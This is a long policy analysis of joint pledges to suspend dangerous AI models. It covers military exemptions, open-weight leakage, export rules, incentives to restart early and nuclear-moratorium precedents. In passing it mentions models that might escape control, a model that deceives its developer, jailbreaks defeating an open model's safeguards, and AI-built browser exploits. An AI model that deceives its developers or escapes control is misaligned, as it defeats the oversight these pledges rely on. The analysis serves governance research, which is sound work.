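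Seven months probably overstates how technically difficult the change was. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21. Michael said work on Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence data, had moved months before September and the change had "been great". Offices also varied in how much they relied on AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, so some offices had little AI to lose.

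However, the Pentagon could move to OpenAI's and xAI's models, and a joint suspension would take those models away on the same day. A rollback would be less disruptive if the older version already had security approval, which a government that expects to join a suspension could arrange in advance.

Under the Pentagon's exemption rule, a unit could keep using Claude only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A lawyer for government contractors still expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

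Officials had to prioritise removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The parties to a suspension pledge would be more likely to exempt those systems. But if they think a model is dangerous, they should be most reluctant to leave it running where a failure would do the most damage.

### Whether a company may switch off an army's system

An American developer may no longer be free to include its military customers in a pledge. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. A rollback would presumably need approval too. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The rule could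 affect much of the industry. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, explains the demand as a way for the government to manage its dependence on a technology it "cannot easily walk away from" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The government can still order its own systems shut off, so a pledge that covers those systems must include the government as a party.

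A company that switched off a military AI system without permission could be labelled a security risk as well as lose its contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic on September 25. The relevant law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The judges held, by two votes to one, that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On that reading, officials could apply the label even if a company acted for safety reasons.

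The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to deceptive or subversive conduct, not to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. In October a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). Unless the ruling changes, a careful company would want a military exemption to protect itself, whatever it thought of the danger.

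### One model for a hospital, a bank and an army

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. A large language model is an extreme case, because the same parameters can summarise a patient's history, flag a suspicious payment and sort intelligence reports. If hospitals and the military use the same model, the parties can't suspend the military's model while exempting the hospitals'.

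A commitment could exempt entire customers, but then a hospital's marketing department would keep its access along with the emergency ward. Exempting particular uses would be more precise. A bank could lose the chatbot that sells loans but keep the system that checks payments, since people who can't pay may go without food or medicine. However, enforcing such an exemption would require someone to monitor what each customer asked the model to do, and outsiders can't do that on a classified network.

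Customers may not know they depend on a suspended model. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often build on one another's products, so the Pentagon's contractors could struggle to find where they were using Claude. A hospital would have the same problem. If its supplier's supplier used the model and wasn't also exempt, the hospital's own exemption would not protect it.

A separate copy of the model, on separate machines that only listed customers can reach, would be easier to inspect. It would also protect against misuse by anyone else, but would do much less to protect against a model that might escape.

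### Ways to keep exemptions small

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Stops a party adding uses after the trigger | May omit a use that turns out to save lives |
| Expiry date | Makes the party justify each renewal | Renewal can become routine |
| Outside review | Takes the decision away from the party that benefits | Slow, and hard to apply to secret systems |
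| Reduced capability | Gives exempt users an older, safer version | Some work may need the newer one |
| Matching exemptions | Stop one side gaining on the other | Two equal exemptions can still leave a serious danger |

A suspension may last only weeks, but a full round of methyl bromide exemptions took up to three years, so the reviewers would need to approve exempt uses before a suspension is triggered. Waivers under the June memorandum can last a year, which could be longer than the suspension. A one-month limit would be better for AI, and a hospital that asked for a renewal could be required to show what it had done to find a substitute.

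Reduced capability seems the most useful safeguard. If B's exempt customers get an older version that passes the safety test and causes no expected harm, A loses only the 3*e* in custom. B could then exempt up to two-thirds of its use before A would be better off without the pledge, compared with 22 per cent if exempt customers kept the suspect version. Reduced capability is also the only safeguard in the table that would work against a model that might escape, because the dangerous version would be off everywhere.

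Military exemptions are harder to limit because the other side can't see how large they are. Suppose B declares an exemption of 10 per cent, but A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 80 per cent. A's average estimate is then 24 per cent, which is more than it could accept, so it would refuse to sign even though the declared figure is less than half its limit. A percentage of use is also a poor measure of military value, since use by a few analysts choosing targets may matter more than use by a million office workers.

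Armies might accept older versions of their AI systems if their rivals did the same, but each government would want proof, and none is likely to let foreign inspectors onto its classified networks. If governments can't agree on a way to verify compliance, the pledge should openly exclude military systems. Each party can then estimate what the others are running and decide whether a civilian suspension is still worth joining.

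## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A suspension pledge works only if someone can turn the system off. Nobody can turn off every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it themselves. When companies suspend their own systems, their customers can switch to an open-weight model and run it for as long as they like.

### What the developer gives up

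A language model consists of a huge file of numbers and a much shorter program that uses them to calculate an answer. Anyone with both has the whole model. A copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it, force an update or count the copies.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up the ability to suspend every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it released the model's weights in November 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had announced the model as an online service in October and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face and that Huawei had announced support for the model on its chips. Cloud companies could then sell access to the model, and users could compress it or retrain it to answer requests it would have refused.

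If Moonshot joined a suspension now, it could close its apps and its paid service, remove the weights from its own page, and stop publishing updates and new models. It could not delete a copy on a university's server or shut down a host in another country. Licences don't help much either. According to the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026), DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Under a stricter licence, the developer would still have to find and sue each user who ignored it.

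Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, and a thief has no reason to honour a pledge. If a developer has delivered copies to customers' servers, its contracts can require the customers to shut those copies down, but someone has to check every server to confirm that they did.

If company A promised to suspend its systems only once every Moonshot model was off, it would never have to do so. A's reciprocity condition could instead require Moonshot to close its service and publish no new weights. The pledge should also forbid its parties from publishing the weights of a covered system. Otherwise a company could release them a week before a suspension, and its customers could keep using the system.

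### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score at the start of September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Most earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind.

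If Anthropic had found a danger in Fable 5.1 in October, it could have switched the model off while no open-weight model matched it. By December, anyone could download a model with the same overall score.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open model with the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. The estimate rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and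 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which supports the first reason.

For a pledge triggered by a specific dangerous ability, open models' lag in that ability matters more than their lag in overall scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking, 6-7 months, than for overall scores. The best open model at hacking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

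A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What the pledge loses

In the two-firm example, each firm gets −2 a month if both run their systems and 0 if both stop. Suppose outsiders' open models lower each suspended firm's payoff by *x* a month. Each firm then gets −*x* when both stop, so the pledge is worthwhile only while *x* is below 2. Only losses that the suspension causes count towards *x*. Harm from criminals who would have used an open model anyway does not count, because the firms suffer it whether or not they stop.

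The size of *x* depends on how many users move and how dangerous their new model is. When both firms run, each suffers 12 in harm. Suppose a share *s* of all their users moves to open models that do *r* times as much harm per user, and each firm also loses 3*s* in other business to the companies that host those models. Then

*x* = (12*r* + 3)*s*

| Harm per user of open models | Share of users who can move before the pledge stops being worthwhile |
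|---|---|
| Twice that of the suspended systems | 7% |
| The same | 13% |
| Half | 22% |
| None | 67% |

Open-weight models could do more harm per user than closed models, even though they are less capable, because their safeguards are weaker. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but their results are consistent with the fact that nobody can make a user keep the safeguards on a downloaded model.

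The last row of the table applies when the danger is specific to one model. If A's model has learned to deceive its developer, an open model of equal ability may not have the same fault, in which case customers who switch to it do not recreate the danger. If the danger comes from an ability that all sufficiently capable models have, such as finding flaws in software, open models will have it too once they catch up.

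The cost of running the best open models keeps some users from switching to them. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Holding the compressed version would take 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would therefore have to rent access from a host, which can be cheap. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price.

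Who switches to an open model also depends on the task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive, automated work. A company that uses AI to sort invoices could switch easily, while a laboratory that needs the most capable model would lose more by switching. If the invoice company switches, it takes business from the suspended firms but probably does little harm, so it adds to the 3*s* and hardly at all to the 12*rs*.

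Criminals have more reason than most users to find a replacement. If 5 per cent of ordinary users moved to open models but 90 per cent of criminal users did, the suspension would stop nearly all use of AI but prevent little of the crime, and an average figure for *s* would not show this difference.

### Pointless, or limited to the newest systems?

Some people conclude that open weights make suspension pointless, because companies that suspended their models would lose income to hosts of open models while the danger remained. Some customers might never come back, because no supplier can suspend a firm's own copy of a model. Signing a pledge could itself encourage customers to keep an open model ready.

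This is a strong argument against suspending systems whose dangerous abilities are already available for download, but a much weaker one against suspending the newest systems, because companies can still keep an ability out of general use until open models catch up. If open models are six months behind in hacking, and a company discovers two months after launch that its model is too good at it, a suspension could keep that ability from most attackers for about four months. Software companies could use that time to repair the flaws the model can find. The delay might last longer, because a suspension also stops rivals from distilling the model.

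The second conclusion fits the evidence better, but the time gained is short and hard to predict. If the gap in the dangerous ability were as small as Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall gap of 64 days, a company that took two months to notice the problem would gain almost no time by suspending its system. The parties could allow for this by covering only systems that score above the best open model on the agreed test, along with any model that has a dangerous fault of its own.

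### Asking the hosts to stop

In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) asked whether open technology platforms can be controlled. The companies that host open models are probably the best place to try, because most people can't run the largest models themselves.

Under a host pledge, cloud companies would agree to stop serving any open model above the agreed score during a suspension. Suppose 30 per cent of the two firms' users would move to open models as dangerous as the suspended systems, and the hosts that joined would otherwise serve 80 per cent of them. If all the users those hosts turned away gave up, only 6 per cent of the firms' users would move, which is below the 13 per cent limit. If half of those turned away found another host, 18 per cent would move and the pledge would no longer be worthwhile.

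American hosts could cover much of the market. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But a small group of attackers needs only a few servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models of a year earlier, so within about a year some users wouldn't need a host.

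A host can easily remove a model from the models it offers, but to find it on a machine a customer rents, the host would have to inspect the customer's work, which universities and businesses would resist. A pledge by hosts to suspend a model would also cut off its harmless users. Hosts would lose income to deal with a danger in someone else's product, so many might join only if someone paid them or a law required it.

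### Holding the weights back

Developers can't add precautions to copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, but they can take some before they publish the weights. Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). People who download the weights can still try to train those skills back in.

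A staged release gives outsiders time to look for dangers while the developer can still switch the model off. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before it published the weights. If it had waited 90 days, the weights would have come out in late January 2027, 142 days behind Fable 5.1 instead of 64.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders such a delay. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. GLM-5.3 followed within about five months.

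Delaying the release of a model's weights reduces openness. Small companies have to wait, independent researchers can't examine the weights, and the developer chooses who gets early access. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who defend computer systems, some of whom would not be on any developer's early-access list.

Developers or governments could go further and agree not to publish the weights of any future model that scores above a set limit. Some of the best-known uses of open models would probably survive, because they rely on small models that would fall far below any sensible limit. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. The agreement would mainly affect people who want a highly capable model that nobody else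 can switch off. They have a reasonable case, since Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of the export order of June 2026.

A limit on releasing future weights would also have to include almost every capable developer, because one company outside it could publish a model that anyone could use. The Chinese government would have to take part, since China's developers publish the most capable open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

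### China's draft export rules

Chinese officials had been discussing limits since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The draft that China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published on October 16 proposes controls on 23 AI technologies but excludes anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

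According to Nanfengchuang, a large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking for ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the second test, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Developers could still release restricted models openly. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, report that developers applying to release AI technology as open source would automatically get a licence almost immediately. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control.

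Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft rules appeared.

The draft would therefore do little to reduce leakage during a suspension, because it does not restrict existing weights or online services. It could still make a later agreement easier to carry out. If Beijing accepted a joint limit on future weights, it could stop granting automatic licences to models above the agreed score, though neither Beijing nor Moonshot could recall Kimi K3.1 Pro.

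## How a joint suspension ends and who restarts first

Every company that suspends a system expects to restart it, and the first to do so can gain a lot. In the two-firm example, if A restarts a month before B, A gets 7 for that month and B gets −9. Neither firm wants to restart second, so both have a reason to restart early, and if they foresee this, they may not suspend their systems at all.

### Reasoning back from a known end date

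Suppose A and B agree to suspend their systems for twelve months, with no deposit and no court to enforce the agreement. Each will restart as soon as it catches the other running. That threat works only while the firms have future cooperation to lose, and in the twelfth month they have none. Restarting is then better for each firm whatever the other does, so both restart. In the eleventh month, both firms know this will happen whatever they do, so they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

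People rarely reason that far back. In the harder version of Reischmann's experiment, giving fell sharply only at the very end. If a suspension has a known end date, the more likely danger is that companies leave in the last few weeks, each trying to leave slightly before the others.

An uncertain end date gives firms more reason to keep their word. Suppose the suspension has a fixed chance of ending each month, perhaps because an auditor may confirm a repair. A firm that cheats gains 7 once and then loses 2 for every further month the suspension would have lasted. It does at least as well by keeping its word if it expects at least 3.5 further months, so the monthly chance of ending must be no higher than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If the other firm takes two months to notice the cheating instead of one, the limit falls to about 12 per cent.

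A and B also have less reason to cheat at the end of this suspension if they expect to need another, because cheating could prevent the next one. A later suspension of four months would be worth 8 to each firm, slightly more than the 7 it could gain by cheating now. If there were only a 50% chance of a later suspension, it would have to last at least seven months to offset that gain. A deposit is more dependable because it covers the last month whether or not the firms deal with each other again.

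Each firm must also believe that the other would respond to a restart by restarting too. If each running system harmed each firm by more than 13 a month, A would keep its system off even after catching B restarting, because turning it on would add more harm than income. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same problem in its model of two countries that pause AI development. If racing carried an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

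In the model, a pause also becomes harder to keep as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. A country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would therefore be quick enough if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. Under the paper's assumptions, the countries can sustain cooperation until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Those dates depend on invented values for the stakes, but a pause plausibly does become harder to keep wherever computing power keeps growing.

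A scheduled restart helps protect a halt in training near its end, because a secret programme takes months to produce results and a cheat no longer has time to catch up before everyone resumes. It does little to protect a suspension of running systems, because a service that restarts early earns money the same day.

### Getting ready without breaking the rules

A company can fully honor its pledge and still be the first to restart. It can keep servers reserved and the model loaded, ready to start within the hour. If the pledge covers only systems in use, the company can train a successor and launch it on the restart date. It can also sign customers in advance, including its rival's.

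Suppose A is ready when the suspension lawfully ends and B needs another month. If the systems are still dangerous, A gets 7 and B gets −9, the same as if A had cheated. If engineers have removed the danger, A gets 13 and B gets −3, and when both are ready each gets 10. Once the danger is gone, being ready is therefore worth 13 to each firm, whatever the other does. A race to restart safe systems would do little harm, but it gives both firms a reason to declare their repairs finished too soon. A deposit based on a gain of 7 would also be too small by almost half once the repairs had worked.

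Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI developers to spend the last months before a known expiry date preparing to speed up if they are confident that governments won't renew the agreement. Governments would have to restrict these preparations as well, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI progress could be when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that after a six-month pause in training, developers would return with better hardware and make a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which according to Axios' *First look* (2026) would delay superintelligence to 2040, raises this problem on a much larger scale because the United States and China would hold back software progress while they kept building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with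 dry tinder* estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made AI improve itself five times faster, progress would be 25 times as fast as before if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. Under the plan, companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, and a governing consortium would ban the most dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could immediately use all the banned algorithms.

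If training continued during a suspension of a few months, each company would have months of unreleased improvements to launch on the same day. The pledge should therefore apply the agreed test to successor systems as well as the suspended ones. Outsiders who hold parts of an encryption key could stop any company from restarting early. Advance sales are harder to control, because a promise not to sign each other's customers would look even more like cartel behavior than the suspension does.

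### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once suspended nuclear testing together without agreeing how they would resume it. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put great political pressure on Washington. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests.

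President Eisenhower then offered to stop US testing for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He was prepared to renew the halt each year if inspections were working and the wider arms talks were making progress. The negotiations would begin on October 31, and all three nuclear powers, including Britain, hurried through tests in September and October.

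The Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons for a few days after the deadline. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that this "relieves the United States from any obligation" but continued the American halt "for the time being". The Soviet tests then ended, and the moratorium held because the United States had chosen to overlook a breach of the reciprocity condition in the first week.

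American officials soon began preparing for the end of the moratorium, without breaking it. The Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, had ordered plans for a limited series of tests as early as February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. In 1959 he warned that the larger series would need $30 million to $40 million by the end of October to stay on schedule. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, he explained that he was holding back most of the money until the outcome of the talks was clearer. He would continue modest preparations for underground tests and buy only the parts that took longest to obtain.

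The government extended the halt by two months, to December 31, 1959. As the deadline approached, New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, said on television that testing should resume because "we cannot afford to fall behind", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower declined to renew the promise. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he called the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Laboratory work on weapons would continue. From January 1960, the moratorium remained in place without an end date, inspectors or a binding American commitment.

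France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and carried out three more tests there by April 1961. Soviet officials complained that NATO was still testing through one of its members, and the other nuclear powers could not make France stop.

Diplomats narrowed their differences in the spring of 1960, but hopes of an agreement faded after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. After John F. Kennedy became president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to resume nuclear testing, and some officials feared that the Soviets had already done so in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

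Nikita Khrushchev told a rally in June 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing as soon as the United States did. Less than three weeks later, he told his weapons scientists that he would resume that autumn anyway. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) suggests that Khrushchev wanted to look tough during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America. The scientists designed and built the largest bomb in history in under four months, using a casing left over from a project abandoned in the 1950s.

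The Soviet Union announced the end of its moratorium on August 30, claiming that the United States was about to start testing underground. It exploded the first bomb two days later and more than 40 others within about two months. The largest, on October 30, had a yield of 50 megatons, more than 3,300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The underground tests Kennedy ordered on September 5 began in the middle of the month, but American atmospheric tests did not start until April 25, 1962. In The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said the United States couldn't simply stay ready to test, because good scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he nevertheless postponed some tests during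 the next round of talks, while keeping the ability to resume at any time. American negotiators then gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in exchange for Soviet acceptance of a withdrawal clause, so the 1963 treaty, unlike the moratorium, stated how a party could leave.

### What the moratorium suggests about AI

The three powers refrained from testing for 20 months after the moratorium's end date, which the simplest form of backward reasoning does not explain. A crisis over Berlin probably did more to end the moratorium than any calculation about its last day.

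But the Soviet Union did prepare, while formally complying with the moratorium, for a restart that the United States could not quickly match. Kennedy called this deception, although the moratorium didn't forbid preparations and the American government had made its own. Testing was also more frequent after the restart. The superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by them and Britain in the six years from 1953 to 1958.

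Eisenhower's promise of advance notice was a good idea, but neither side made it binding. Suppose A must give notice before restarting, and B can use that time to prepare to restart on the same day. A then gets −2 from restarting, rather than the 7 it would get without notice, so it does better by staying off and getting 0. The notice period must be at least as long as the slowest party needs to prepare. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice, when the United States needed about two weeks to begin even underground tests. OpenAI announced its October 2026 restart three weeks after it happened, which would have been too late to help a partner.

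AI differs from nuclear testing in several ways that make a joint suspension harder to maintain. A nuclear test gives scientists data that may improve weapons years later, and Kennedy conceded that the Soviet test series had not by itself given Moscow superiority. A restarted AI service earns money at once, and the customers it gains may never return to their previous provider. Instruments in other countries detected the larger nuclear explosions, but they cannot detect a company's engineers using a suspended model.

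A joint suspension of AI systems may be easier to resolve than the moratorium on nuclear weapons tests was, because it can end well if engineers fix the fault. No repair could make nuclear tests acceptable to a rival, so the moratorium needed diplomats to replace it with a treaty.

### Choosing a rule for the restart

Negotiators have few precedents for deciding when a joint suspension should end. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it could end. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. Company policies can be just as incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta has a four-step process for pausing development but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.

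| Rule | Who can block the restart | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody, unless the pledge allows an extension | Companies with more cash than their rivals, if they can win an extension |
| Proof of repair | Whoever sets or runs the test | Companies outside the suspension, and a party whose successor isn't ready |
| Vote | One party if the vote must be unanimous, otherwise a large enough group | The same companies, which can now vote for delay |
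| Outside certificate | The certifier, by refusing or by working slowly | A certifier that fears blame for an accident |
| Staged restart | Whoever approves the next stage | Companies that do better under the limits than at full use |

**A fixed date** is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. It also gives everyone a deadline to prepare for. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships until the end of 1936. Before it expired, Japan was already designing the Yamato, which far exceeded the limit, and it laid the ship's keel in November 1937.

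Campaigners and treaty designers disagree about whether to set an end date. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* asks for a pause that lasts until developers can prove that they can build AI safely. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that such treaties eventually collapse, as the American and Russian START treaties did after thirty years, and that it is better to resume "under good conditions" than in the middle of a chaotic race. Finke proposes a compromise for limits on training. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A suspension of deployed systems could use the same design, with a first term of 30 days and one short extension.

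**Proof of repair** makes the restart depend on whether the danger has been fixed, as Alaga and Schuett recommend with their safety thresholds. It is hard to know what to accept as proof. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a worldwide halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, but two companies could disagree for years about what that phrase means. A suspension prompted by one known fault can have a much narrower test for restarting.

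**A vote** lets the parties weigh evidence that no test captures, but they may vote out of self-interest. Suppose five companies must all agree to restart, and each has a 10 per cent chance of preferring delay for commercial reasons. The chance that at least one blocks the restart is about 41 per cent. If the systems restart unless at least three companies vote to stay off, the chance of a block for commercial reasons falls below 1 per cent. Restarting by default is dangerous if most of the companies are impatient to restart, so it is suitable only when the systems must also pass a test.

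**An outside certificate** takes the decision away from the companies, but the certifier has its own reason to be cautious, because people will blame it for an accident after a restart and hardly ever for a month of lost revenue. A pledge could give it ten days to certify a repair or explain its refusal in writing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses certification for withdrawal rather than for restarts. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and help others certify that it will be unable to build or deploy dangerous AI afterwards. A company that accepted those terms could not restart the suspect system even after leaving the pledge.

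**A staged restart** brings everyone back at the same reduced level. If both firms return at a quarter of their former use, each gains less by jumping to full service than it would from a full suspension. When both run at a share *a* of their former use, the gain from jumping is 7(1 − *a*), as long as the systems are still dangerous and harm grows with use.

| Level at which both firms run | Monthly gain from jumping to full use | Deposit if *p* = 1/2 |
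|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 14 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 3.5 |

If the repair has failed, each firm loses only 0.5 a month at the first stage, and engineers may spot the fault before most users return. Restarting in stages offers little protection against a model that might escape.

The parties must also decide what "the same level" means. Suppose A had 80 million users and B had 20 million. If each restarts at a quarter of its former use, A returns with 20 million users and B with 5 million. If each is instead capped at 20 million users, B can recover all of its users while A is still missing three-quarters of its own. B would then have little reason to approve the next stage quickly.

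The penalty for jumping ahead should be one that the other parties are willing to impose. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that either country would do so, because the attacker would lose its own data centres in return and would not improve its chances in the race that followed. It would be much easier to confiscate part of the offender's deposit and send the offender back one stage.

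### When only one system was faulty

Under the repaired pledge between A and B, each firm suspends only its own systems that score above the mark, so a firm with a safe system never has to stop. The problem arises when a pledge makes everyone stop as a precaution. Suppose A's system fails, both firms suspend, and a week later the auditor finds nothing wrong with B's system.

If B restarts while A works on its repair, B gets 13 a month and A gets −3. If B has to wait, both get 0. Keeping a safe system off protects nobody and deprives B's customers of a service. But if B can restart first, A has the same reason to test late or less rigorously as it would if it had to stop alone.

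B could instead restart for its existing customers only. B would get its usual 10, and A would get 0, as it would have if B had waited. Or B could serve anyone and pay A 3 a month out of its 13, which would also leave B with 10 and A with 0. Competitors would need legal permission for either arrangement, and a regulator could impose the first one directly.

B's system could also have the fault despite passing the test. If the chance of a shared fault was 30 per cent before the test, and the test catches 90 per cent of such faults without false alarms, the chance after a pass is about 4 per cent. The expected harm to each firm is then roughly 0.25 a month, which is small compared with B's earnings. A much greater danger to the public could justify a second, independent test before B restarts.

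A will usually want to finish its repair quickly, because it earns nothing while its system is off. But if A has more cash than B, or fears losing its customers for good, it may prefer to keep both systems off longer. B's wait should therefore end when the auditor has finished checking B's system, however long A's repair takes.
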